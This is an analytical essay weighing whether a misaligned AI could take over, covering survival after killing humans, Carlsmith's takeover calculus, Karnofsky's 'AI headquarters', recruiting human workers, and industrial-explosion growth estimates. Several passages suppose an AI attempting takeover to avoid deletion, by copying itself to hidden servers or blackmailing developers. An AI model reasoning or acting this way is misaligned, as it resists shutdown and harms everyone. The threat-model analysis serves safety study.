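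Some AI systems might not care about surviving. Heninger says that his argument fails for them, but so does much of the usual reason to expect an AI to kill everyone, since an AI without long-term goals has less use for the world's resources. An AI whose only goal was to bring industrial pollution to zero by a certain date, however, could achieve it by killing everyone, and would lose nothing it valued if its electricity supply then failed. Heninger accepts that such "murder-suicide" is possible, as it is among humans, but finds it less worrying than killing for power.

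Heninger's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI dependent on today's industry would kill everyone without warning. But such an AI could act before it can run a complete industry, as long as it could build one from whatever is left before its own hardware fails. In a comment published with the essay, a reader similarly objects that Heninger overstates the AI's difficulties because he never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

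### Could an AI live on scavenged parts?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, does try to solve them. He imagines that everyone drops dead, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and solar panel, and they can build another robot whenever they find enough parts. Byrnes asks what is going to break within weeks or months.

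He points out that solar cells work for 30 years, and he cites reports of GPUs lasting for decades. The AI would treat its chips as irreplaceable, keeping them free of dust and much cooler than normal. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and he thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. Robots could repair each other, and even a clumsy $20,000 robot built by students can vacuum a floor or cook a meal. Learning to make new chips would take a long while, but the AI would have "all the time in the world".

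Byrnes also expects a minimal chip industry to be far simpler than ours, which companies have optimised for cost. Today's most advanced factories print patterns quickly with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler machines, but they work too slowly to be economical. An AI with no competitors could accept slow production and fill square kilometres of warehouses with these simpler machines.

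A critic replied that grids would collapse within days and power generation would break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI with no electricity for its projects. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and other common parts. The critic then conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

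They still disagreed about how much computing power the first dangerous AI would need. The critic expected it to need more than Byrnes did, and present-day systems support the critic. An Nvidia H100 draws up to about 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 70 watts over day and night, so one chip would need about ten panels, plus batteries. A server with eight chips, which is closer to what a large model requires, would need well over a hundred panels, including those to power cooling and other equipment. An AI that already had a few hundred working robots could manage this, but two robots would have trouble collecting and wiring everything before their own batteries ran out.

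Failing chips are less of a problem for Byrnes's scenario than Titan's record might suggest. If the AI started with 100 million usable chips and they failed at *GATE*'s rate of 0.3 a year, about 5 million would be left after ten years and 250,000 after twenty. This would be a disaster for an AI population that needed all 100 million, but not for one that could think well enough with a few thousand. Chips in storage would also wear out more slowly than chips in use.

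The robots are the weaker part of the plan. If Lee is right that current robots need repair after days or weeks, two of them could spend most of their time fixing each other, and might both break at once. The AI could put off mining metal and making motors for as long as it could scavenge them from other machines. But an AI that began with thousands of robots, a protected power supply and a store of spare parts would have far better odds than one that began with two robots. Byrnes gives good reason to think that an AI could survive without a complete industry, but he doesn't show that it could survive without preparing.

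### Why an AI might gamble before it is ready

A cautious AI would wait until it had the robots and spare parts. But waiting has risks of its own, because its developers might shut it down or retrain it, or another AI might take over first. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats an AI's decision to attempt a takeover as a comparison between its favourite takeover plan and its best benign alternative, which means the best thing it could do without taking over. Five factors matter:

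- how satisfied the AI would be with the benign alternative;
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover, which Carlsmith calls its ambition;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (its inhibition);
- how likely it thinks the plan is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these roughly as an expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the probability of success, *W* the value of success after subtracting the AI's inhibitions, *F* the value of failure, and *B* the value of the benign alternative. An attempt is then rational, from the AI's point of view, if

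*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and carrying on as it is at 60 (the numbers are invented). It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it is 90% sure that it could kill everyone but only 10% sure that it could keep itself running afterwards, its overall chance is 9%, so it waits. Now suppose it learns that its developers will delete it next week, which lowers the value of carrying on to 5. A 9% chance is now good enough, because the AI has little to lose if it kills everyone and then shuts down in a blackout a month later.

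What an AI would gain from a takeover also depends on the state of the world afterwards. Carlsmith compares an AI to someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If a world of dead factories is worth 20 to the AI instead of 100, it needs a 25% chance of success even when it faces deletion, and 9% is no longer enough. Dependence on humans therefore discourages an AI from killing everyone in two ways, because it lowers the AI's chance of survival and reduces the value of what it would gain.

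A rival affects when an AI would act. If another year of preparation would double the AI's chance of success from 30% to 60%, and losing the opportunity is as bad as failing, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the opportunity during that year is below 50%. An AI that expects a competitor with different goals to take over within months might act on much worse odds than it would otherwise accept.

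These pressures expose a real weakness in Heninger's argument, which treats an untested gamble as unacceptable without accounting for what would happen to the AI if it declined. But they give an AI reason to act soon, not necessarily to kill everyone. It could instead copy itself to hidden servers, blackmail its developers, or seize control while leaving the power workers alive, any of which might prevent its deletion without cutting off its electricity. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to go rogue assumes an AI that can take over extremely easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, whereas failure would be a serious concern for one that still needed people to run its power stations.

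### A model of the race

Janne M. Korhonen's *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* (2026) turns the problem into a small interactive model. It has three variables, each on an abstract scale: human industrial capacity *H*, autonomous machine industry *M*, and working computing hardware *C*. A further quantity, *S*, is the industrial support that the AI can draw on from either source. Machine industry contributes little to *S* until it approaches a threshold, the point of industrial closure, and then its contribution rises sharply. With simplified symbols for the constants, the equations are:

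- d*H*/d*t* = *aH*(1 − *H*) − *D*(*M*)*H*. Human industry regrows at a rate set by *a*, while the AI disrupts it at rate *D*. A patient AI keeps *D* low until its machine industry is mature.
- d*M*/d*t* = *bCS*(1 − *M*) − *kM*. Machine industry grows when the AI has both computing hardware and industrial support, and wears out at rate *k*.
- d*C*/d*t* = *c*(*S* − *C*). Computing hardware rises or falls towards the level that industry can support.

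Users can change how strongly the AI disrupts human industry, how long it delays, how fast it builds, where the threshold lies, and how well human industry recovers. The model then classifies the result as human-system persistence, mixed dependence, joint collapse, machine industrial closure, or ambiguous.

Joint collapse, the murder-suicide case, can happen if the AI wrecks human industry while its own is still below the threshold. Support falls, followed by computing hardware. Machine industry's growth depends on the product of the two, so halving both cuts growth to a quarter, while wear continues as before. The machine sector can then shrink even though the AI is trying to expand it.

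In the equations, human industry shrinks but does not disappear if the AI disrupts it at a constant rate below *a*. For example, with *a* at 0.10 and disruption at 0.05, it settles at half its full capacity. The equations also imply that an AI could wait indefinitely and never reach closure. Even with full support and full computing hardware, machine industry levels off at *b*/(*b* + *k*). If *b* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1, that level is 0.75, which is too low for an AI that needs 0.8. It would have to build faster or build machines that last longer.

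Korhonen says that the model is illustrative and gives no probabilities. None of its parameters comes from data. It is also of little use for assessing Byrnes's scenario, because it assumes that computing hardware decays at a fixed rate, whereas an AI relying on carefully kept chips would try to slow that decay. The model is useful mainly because it shows that the order of events can matter as much as the AI's abilities, since the same AI might collapse if it attacked early but survive if it attacked late.

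A simpler calculation illustrates how long the AI's chips would have to last, though it is not a forecast. Suppose that when everyone dies, the AI's machine industry has 1% of the capacity it needs to sustain itself, and that this capacity doubles every year. It has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 years. If all the chips stop working after five years, the industry has reached only 32% of the capacity it needs, and the AI shuts down. If they last seven years, the industry becomes self-sustaining about four months before they fail.

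The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Starting at 10% instead of 1%, or doubling every six months, cuts the time to 3.3 years, while doubling every two years lengthens it to 13.3 years. Chips would also fail gradually. At *GATE*'s failure rate, about 14% would still work after 6.6 years, which might be enough for an AI that could manage with fewer copies of itself.

Assuming steady doubling is probably too generous to the AI. Factories with 1% of the capacity the AI needs would still get nearly all their parts and materials from human industry, and those deliveries would stop on the first day. If the AI left people alive for the same 6.6 years, the deliveries would continue, and new chips would keep arriving to replace the old ones.

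## Could an AI take power while people still do the physical work?

An AI that left people alive would keep its workforce, but it would also leave alive everyone who might resist it. It would have to gain and hold power over the same people who run its power stations, repair its data centres and make its chips. Kings and emperors faced much the same problem, and some dynasties still held power for centuries.

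### Four kinds of help

People might work for a misaligned AI in four situations:

- Accomplices know that they are helping an AI gain power. They might expect a reward, or think it would rule better than people do.
- Deceived helpers know that they are part of something unusual but believe something false about it, for example that a government is behind it.
- Coerced workers help because they fear what will happen if they refuse.
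- Ordinary employees do a job for pay and never learn that an AI ultimately controls the company.

Accomplices may change their minds and go to the police, and deceived helpers may find out the truth. Coerced workers need guards, and somebody has to pay, persuade or threaten the guards. Ordinary employees cause none of these problems, since they have nothing to confess and no obvious reason to rebel. They would also be by far the largest group, because paid workers already do nearly all the work that keeps AI running.

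Rulers have long governed mainly through people who did not choose them. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, administered nearly 300 million people in India. Indian clerks, railwaymen and soldiers did most of the work, and British rule could continue without their approval as long as they kept doing it.

But the British had already conquered India. Ordinary employees can keep a ruler in power without meaning to, whereas seizing power usually takes some people who will knowingly give or obey unusual orders, unless society hands over authority voluntarily. Lee makes this objection in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), arguing that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money but would need co-conspirators who would help for months or years and hide this from their friends and families. He finds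 it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that kind of loyalty in many people, since it would have no friends or family and could not meet anyone in person.

Lee's historical example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make one, but building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it. The example also supports the opposing view, because most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were making a bomb. A secret project can use a huge workforce that doesn't understand it, as long as the employer looks legitimate. Szilard lacked the authority to have factories built without explaining what they were for, and an AI would need control of an institution with that authority.

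### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside why AI systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could succeed if they did.

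He imagines that around 2036 a developer builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Drawing on a report by Cotra, he assumes that training this system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for one year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

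Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, but he doesn't find this very comforting. He expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and he imagines them mostly behaving well until they have a chance to act together. They would need at least one place where nobody could shut them down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might officially own it, or a government might agree to protect it. The AI systems there could make money, build factories and develop weapons until people were as hesitant to attack them as they now are to attack many small countries.

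In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee replies to Karnofsky by imagining an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants to build an army. Lee argues that almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The people hired to work there will realize they are building killer robots, and some will report it. If the AI built on a deserted island instead, it would need ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

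One of Lee's readers answers that an AI would not need loyal conspirators if it could subvert the systems that millions of people already take directions from. Warehouse staff follow a computer's packing instructions, and drivers follow the routes on their maps. Lee calls these good examples but has trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams to taking over the world. His objection is strong against an AI that raises its own army in secret, but much weaker against one that comes to direct an existing army, police force or robot manufacturer, because those already have their permits and staff.

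Karnofsky's general picture has held up better than his numbers. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and AI agents have begun to hire staff. But the figure of 300 million copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it, and developers have trained today's leading models with far less than 10³⁰ operations. If a human-level remote worker took only 10²⁷ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies. Models that reason at length before answering also use more computation for each task, which lowers the number further. But AI companies have built data centres to serve customers as well as to train models, so the number of copies no longer depends on the training hardware alone. AI workers could still plausibly become extremely numerous, but perhaps not as suddenly as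 Karnofsky's calculation suggests.

However many there are, remote workers can't change a fuse. They would need robots or people to do it for them.

### A thousand workers or tens of millions?

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need if it supplied all the expertise and directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asks whether a thousand or a few thousand people doing unskilled work could sustain an AI population. In this scenario, millions of robots would do most of the physical work and people would do the remaining tasks, like the workers who pick things up and put them down in today's almost fully automated factories. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, though he later says he doesn't know whether the figure is millions or hundreds of millions.

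Lee's main reason is geography. A robot may do 99% of a job, but a person still has to be there for the other 1%. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He thinks there are so many jobs like this, in so many places, that the AI could not gather all its workers in one area.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of places. Suppose that the AI's industry has 100,000 sites, each of which needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering it with 40-hour shifts takes 4.2 people per site, or 420,000 in total, even if most of them spend the day waiting for something to break. A thousand workers could cover only about 240 sites. To reach Lee's tens of millions, there would have to be several million sites, or dozens of people on duty at each. (If AI direction made workers more productive, fewer might be enough.)

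Lee may be counting too many sites, because he has in mind everything that a modern civilisation makes. An industry that served only AI systems would not need shoe factories or supermarkets. But it is hard to say what else it could leave out, and Collier, the moderator, doubts that anyone can easily separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy.

The number of workers an AI needs matters because a small group would be easier to control. A thousand people would fit in one guarded town, and the AI could choose them carefully, pay them extravagantly or threaten them. Tens of millions of people would live in many countries under different governments, and threatening them all would take an enormous police force, whose members might also refuse. But a small workforce would be more vulnerable, because each worker would be harder to replace and an army could capture the town.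 A large workforce is already at work, so the AI would not need to coerce it unless people found out whom they were working for and objected.

### How well can AI persuade people?

In short text conversations, AI already persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They still did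 worse than the AI until they received extra coaching and the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per participant and the AI by about 21 pence.

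But most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no detectable effect on new donations. An AI that needed someone's help for years would have to keep persuading them.

Getting people to act is also different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not. An AI whose aims almost nobody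 shared would have few supporters to mobilise unless it hid those aims.

Participants in all these experiments were paid to take part, and most people do not debate policy with chatbots in their free time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by recruiting 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots subtly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. In a ballot on the proposal, the stealth approach would have made a difference of roughly 1 percentage point and the open conversation roughly 21.

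The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it happen. Even this limited effort made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would be easier to detect.

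None of these studies tested whether an AI could persuade people to keep a dangerous secret, break the law or work on something for months. They weaken Lee's suggestion that an AI would be a poor persuader because it lacks a human presence, but they don't show that it could inspire lasting loyalty. They also measure average effects on thousands of people, which are a poor guide to how the most willing person in a million would respond, and that is the kind of person an AI would look for if it needed only a few accomplices. An AI would hardly need persuasion to recruit ordinary employees, because a job offer would be enough.

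### AI systems that hire people

AI agents have already made some job offers. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also placed large, unnecessary orders. SFist (2026) reports that Luna hired two people without telling them in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got one of the two to come in at the last minute. When a café run by Andon's agents needed a barista, the lead agent screened applications, held phone interviews and made the offer, according to Fortune (2026).

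The AI manager of Andon's café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame" for its stranger purchases. An earpiece society would need an AI manager that supplied all the judgement and used people only for physical work, but the Stockholm staff were still supplying some of the judgement.

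Other people do one-off tasks through RentAHuman, an online marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February 2026, soon after its launch. At least 99 came through channels designed for software, although a person could have been behind any of them. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers. The tasks typically paid $25 and had attracted over 50,000 applications, but only 37 were marked as complete, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job.

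The marketplace has grown since then, at least on paper. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but in October *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described its success as symbolic. Many people are willing to take orders from an AI for money, but so far there has been little work for them.

Some of those people may not know that they are working for an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the marketplace labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that this kind of hiring spreads responsibility along a chain of people and AI agents, making it unclear who is answerable for the result.

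These cases are still far from an AI employer that people can't dismiss. Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff of its San Francisco shop, and it steps in when needed. A court could order the company to close the shop, and a bank could freeze its account. The cases are evidence that AI can recruit and manage a few people, though badly in places, while the human owners want it to, but not that it could continue against the owners' wishes or run a chip factory. The chip industry's workers already have employers, so an AI would have to gain control of those employers rather than recruit workers one at a time. That is a harder task, and no experiment has tested it.

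### Could people simply refuse?

If an AI depended on tens of millions of people, those people could stop working or cut off its electricity. Lee therefore argues that the best defence is to keep people in control of the physical world. In 2015, hackers shut down part of Ukraine's power grid, cutting off electricity to about 200,000 people, but utility workers bypassed the computers and restored it within hours. Lee recommends that power plants and other critical systems run on separate networks, with human workers on site.

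The variety of work an AI needs would also help its opponents. Suppose it relies on 50 trades, and each has a 5% chance per year of a strike long enough to ruin the AI. If the strikes are independent, the chance of getting through a year without one is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but an AI that depended on many trades would have good reason to avoid angering the workers in any of them.

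The AI might avoid such strikes by paying people well. Most strikes are about pay and conditions, and they end when the employer offers enough. Power workers who struck against an AI might win higher wages and shorter hours, and the AI would still be in charge. The threat of strikes would probably do more to make the AI treat its workers decently than to remove it from power.

Removing it would require people to act together at considerable risk. Consider a worker who would gain *G* if a general strike ended the AI's rule and lose *L* if the strike failed. If *q* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which means that *q* must be above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the worker needs to think that success is more likely than not. If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the worker needs to be 90% sure. (The real problem is worse,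 because anyone can stay at work and hope that others take the risk.)

Dependence on the AI increases *L*. If the AI ran the banks, the food supply and the hospitals' computers, people could lose their savings or their medicine as well as their jobs if a strike failed. Everyone might then prefer a successful strike to the AI's rule, yet stay at work because nobody was confident enough that the others would walk out.

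Cutting the power has a similar drawback. Most data centres have backup generators and most homes don't, so a short blackout would hurt the public while the AI could keep running. A longer one would stop the generators once their fuel ran out, but it would also shut down water pumps and hospitals. The more of society's work an AI did, the more people would suffer from switching it off, even if they could cut its power without affecting the rest of the grid.

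People also have to know they are working for an AI before they can refuse. One of Lee's readers expects humanity to unite as soon as anyone discovers that an AI is manipulating politics. That seems most likely if the discovery is sudden and the evidence clear. An employee whose company makes good decisions and pays on time might see no reason to strike, and might not believe a stranger who said an AI was running it. But secrecy would also restrict the AI, because its company would have to behave like an ordinary one and avoid most of what Lee expects officials and recruits to notice.

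Mass refusal can work even against a ruler that employs much of the population. Gandhi's first nationwide campaign of non-cooperation with British rule in India began in 1920, and millions of people eventually took part in such campaigns. Britain left in 1947 for several reasons, including the cost of the Second World War. But Indians knew who ruled them, and the British had no prospect of replacing Indian workers with machines. An AI that people resisted for 27 years might spend those years building robots to do their jobs.

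## How fast could machines build an industry that runs without people?

An AI that ruled over reluctant workers would want to replace them with machines. It would have to keep the workers content until it could do so. How long that took would depend on whether machines can make everything they need, and on how fast they multiply once they can.

### Industrial closure

A set of machines has reached industrial closure when it can make and repair every part it needs without outside labour or supplies. No single robot has to be able to build another. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, predicts something closer to Butler's city of machines, with various robots and other actuators (devices through which software moves things, such as valves and vehicles) spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for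 other machines.

An industry can make nearly everything it needs and still depend completely on people. Suppose a robotic factory weighs 1,000 tonnes and can make every part of a new factory except for one tonne of chips and other parts that only people can produce. With 1,023 tonnes of these parts in storage, one factory could become 1,024 after ten doublings. If each doubling took a year, the industry would grow a thousandfold in a decade without human help and then stop growing. Twice as many stored parts would add only one more year of growth.

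In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson says that factories with enough workers can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The human workforce grows much more slowly, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so economies today grow mainly through innovation. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove the limit set by the supply of workers.

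### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

The first stage resembles the earpiece society that Cotra and Lee discuss, in which people do the physical work under an AI's direction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about 3 times as productive as average firms. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers lose their jobs to AI and switch to manual work. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10.

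All three factors are uncertain. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong points out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough office workers to double the workforce. Good firms also owe some of their success to good workers, so multiplying the first two factors may count part of the gain twice. Without any new workers, the low ends of the note's ranges, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, give a gain of only about 2.5. Another critic thinks the best workers may be many times better than average, which would raise the estimate. A more basic problem is that ten times as much labour can't make ten times as many cars without ten times as much steel.

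The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate the initial doubling time, meaning how long the stock of robots would take to double at first. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

Their first method compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new physical capital a year, the stock can double in a year. The note says that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry*, a series of official US data, puts manufacturing's value added that year at 2,280.7 billion dollars in 2017 prices. The slip makes no difference to the result, because only the ratio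 matters:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

(The note also inverts the formulas for both methods, though its worked numbers are right.) Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour costs, but robots can work through the night and AI could manage the factories better. They think better management alone might shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, and their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

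The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and matched the most productive people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads it over perhaps ten years. If robots are to double every year, manufacturers have to recover that cost in one year, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost ten times as large. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They trust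 this method less than the first. They also call the whole note rough, and near the end they write "a few years" instead of one. For comparison, the most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

Other writers get similar or shorter payback times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot would return 200% of its price each year after $25,000 in annual spending on electricity, computing and upkeep, paying back its price in about six months. Binder gets six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. At such returns, outside investors would be eager to fund more robots, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

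Payback times assume that people pay for a robot's work and sell it motors and steel, but a robot would earn nothing if everyone died. The factory method comes closer to measuring how fast machines could physically build an industry, but it counts everything that manufacturers make, and much of that is useless for building a factory. According to Thomas's *U.S. Production*, US manufacturers added $2.4 trillion of value in 2025, in 2017 prices. Machinery accounted for $141 billion of that, less than half as much as food, drink and tobacco. The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

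Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by past cost reductions in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. At a constant growth rate, this would take nine years.

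### Von Neumann's growth rate

A better estimate has to track what each industry needs from all the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables for this purpose in the 1930s. Each column lists one industry's inputs, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy with fixed production methods could grow if it reinvested everything it made. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the maximum growth factor is the highest ratio of output to input that the economy can reach for every good at once. If this factor is less than 1, the economy shrinks.

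An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One makes machines and the other makes materials, including fuel. For each dollar of yearly output, matrix *A* lists what each industry uses up, and matrix *B* lists the stock of equipment it has to own.

| Needed per $1 of yearly output | To make machines | To make materials |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up (*A*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
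| Materials used up (*A*) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Machines owned (*B*) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Materials owned (*B*) | 0 | 0 |

Let *x* be the list of yearly outputs and *g* the growth rate. If nobody consumes anything, output has to cover what production uses up plus the new equipment needed for growth:

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Suppose the economy makes $100 worth of machines and $50 worth of materials a year. Production uses up 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = $50 worth of materials, which is all of them. It also uses up 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = $15 worth of machines, mostly as spare parts and replacements. That leaves $85 worth of new machines to add to a stock of 1.0 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = $140. The economy therefore grows at 85 ÷ 140, or about 0.61 a year, and doubles in ln(2) ÷ 0.61, or about 1.1 years.

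These outputs were easy to choose because there are only two industries. For larger economies, rearranging the equation gives a general rule:

*g* = 1 ÷ (largest eigenvalue of *B*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹).

Here *I* is the identity matrix. If a matrix multiplies every number in a list by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.647, and 1 ÷ 1.647 is again 0.61. The rule also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this growth, which in this example is $2 worth of machines for every $1 worth of materials.

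### What the US figures imply

Binder applies this method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He adds data on the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He then replaces human workers with robots and computer chips but otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. The resulting economy could double its output roughly every year.

His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses a 398-industry version of the tables and shows how the doubling time changes as he makes the assumptions more realistic. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

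| Assumption added | Doubling time at today's working hours (years) | Doubling time with plants running around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even the slowest of these is far faster than the growth of today's world economy, which Hanson says doubles about every fifteen years. Tables for other industrial countries give similar results, with an average doubling time of 1.3 years if labour is free.

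Robots are a small part of this economy. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up about a fifth of output, machinery 17%, and robots 1.4%. Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, the economy doesn't double in that time, because smelters and power stations take much longer to reproduce themselves. In the tables in Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours, although his August essay says such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

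Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth. Binder estimates that building an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil, while burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An AI that didn't care about people might burn the coal anyway. With plants running around the clock, an all-electric economy doubles in about 1.5 years on solar power and 1.4 on nuclear power, before allowing for delays. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was not enough after a reader of the series objected.

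Better production methods could speed up growth. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on labour, which makes little sense once labour is almost free. Binder finds that US methods from 1947, which used more workers and less machinery, would support more than twice the growth rate of 2017 methods. He thinks an automated economy could double in four to eight months if it chose the best methods from several periods, did without offices, and built cheaper machines that wore out sooner.

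Construction time then becomes a serious limit. Let *r* be the rate at which capital would grow if new factories appeared instantly, and let *T* be the time needed to build them. The actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *re*^(−*gT*).

If *r* is 2 a year and there is no delay, capital doubles about every four months. If factories take a year to build, it doubles every ten months. Making the machines twice as productive would shorten this only to seven months.

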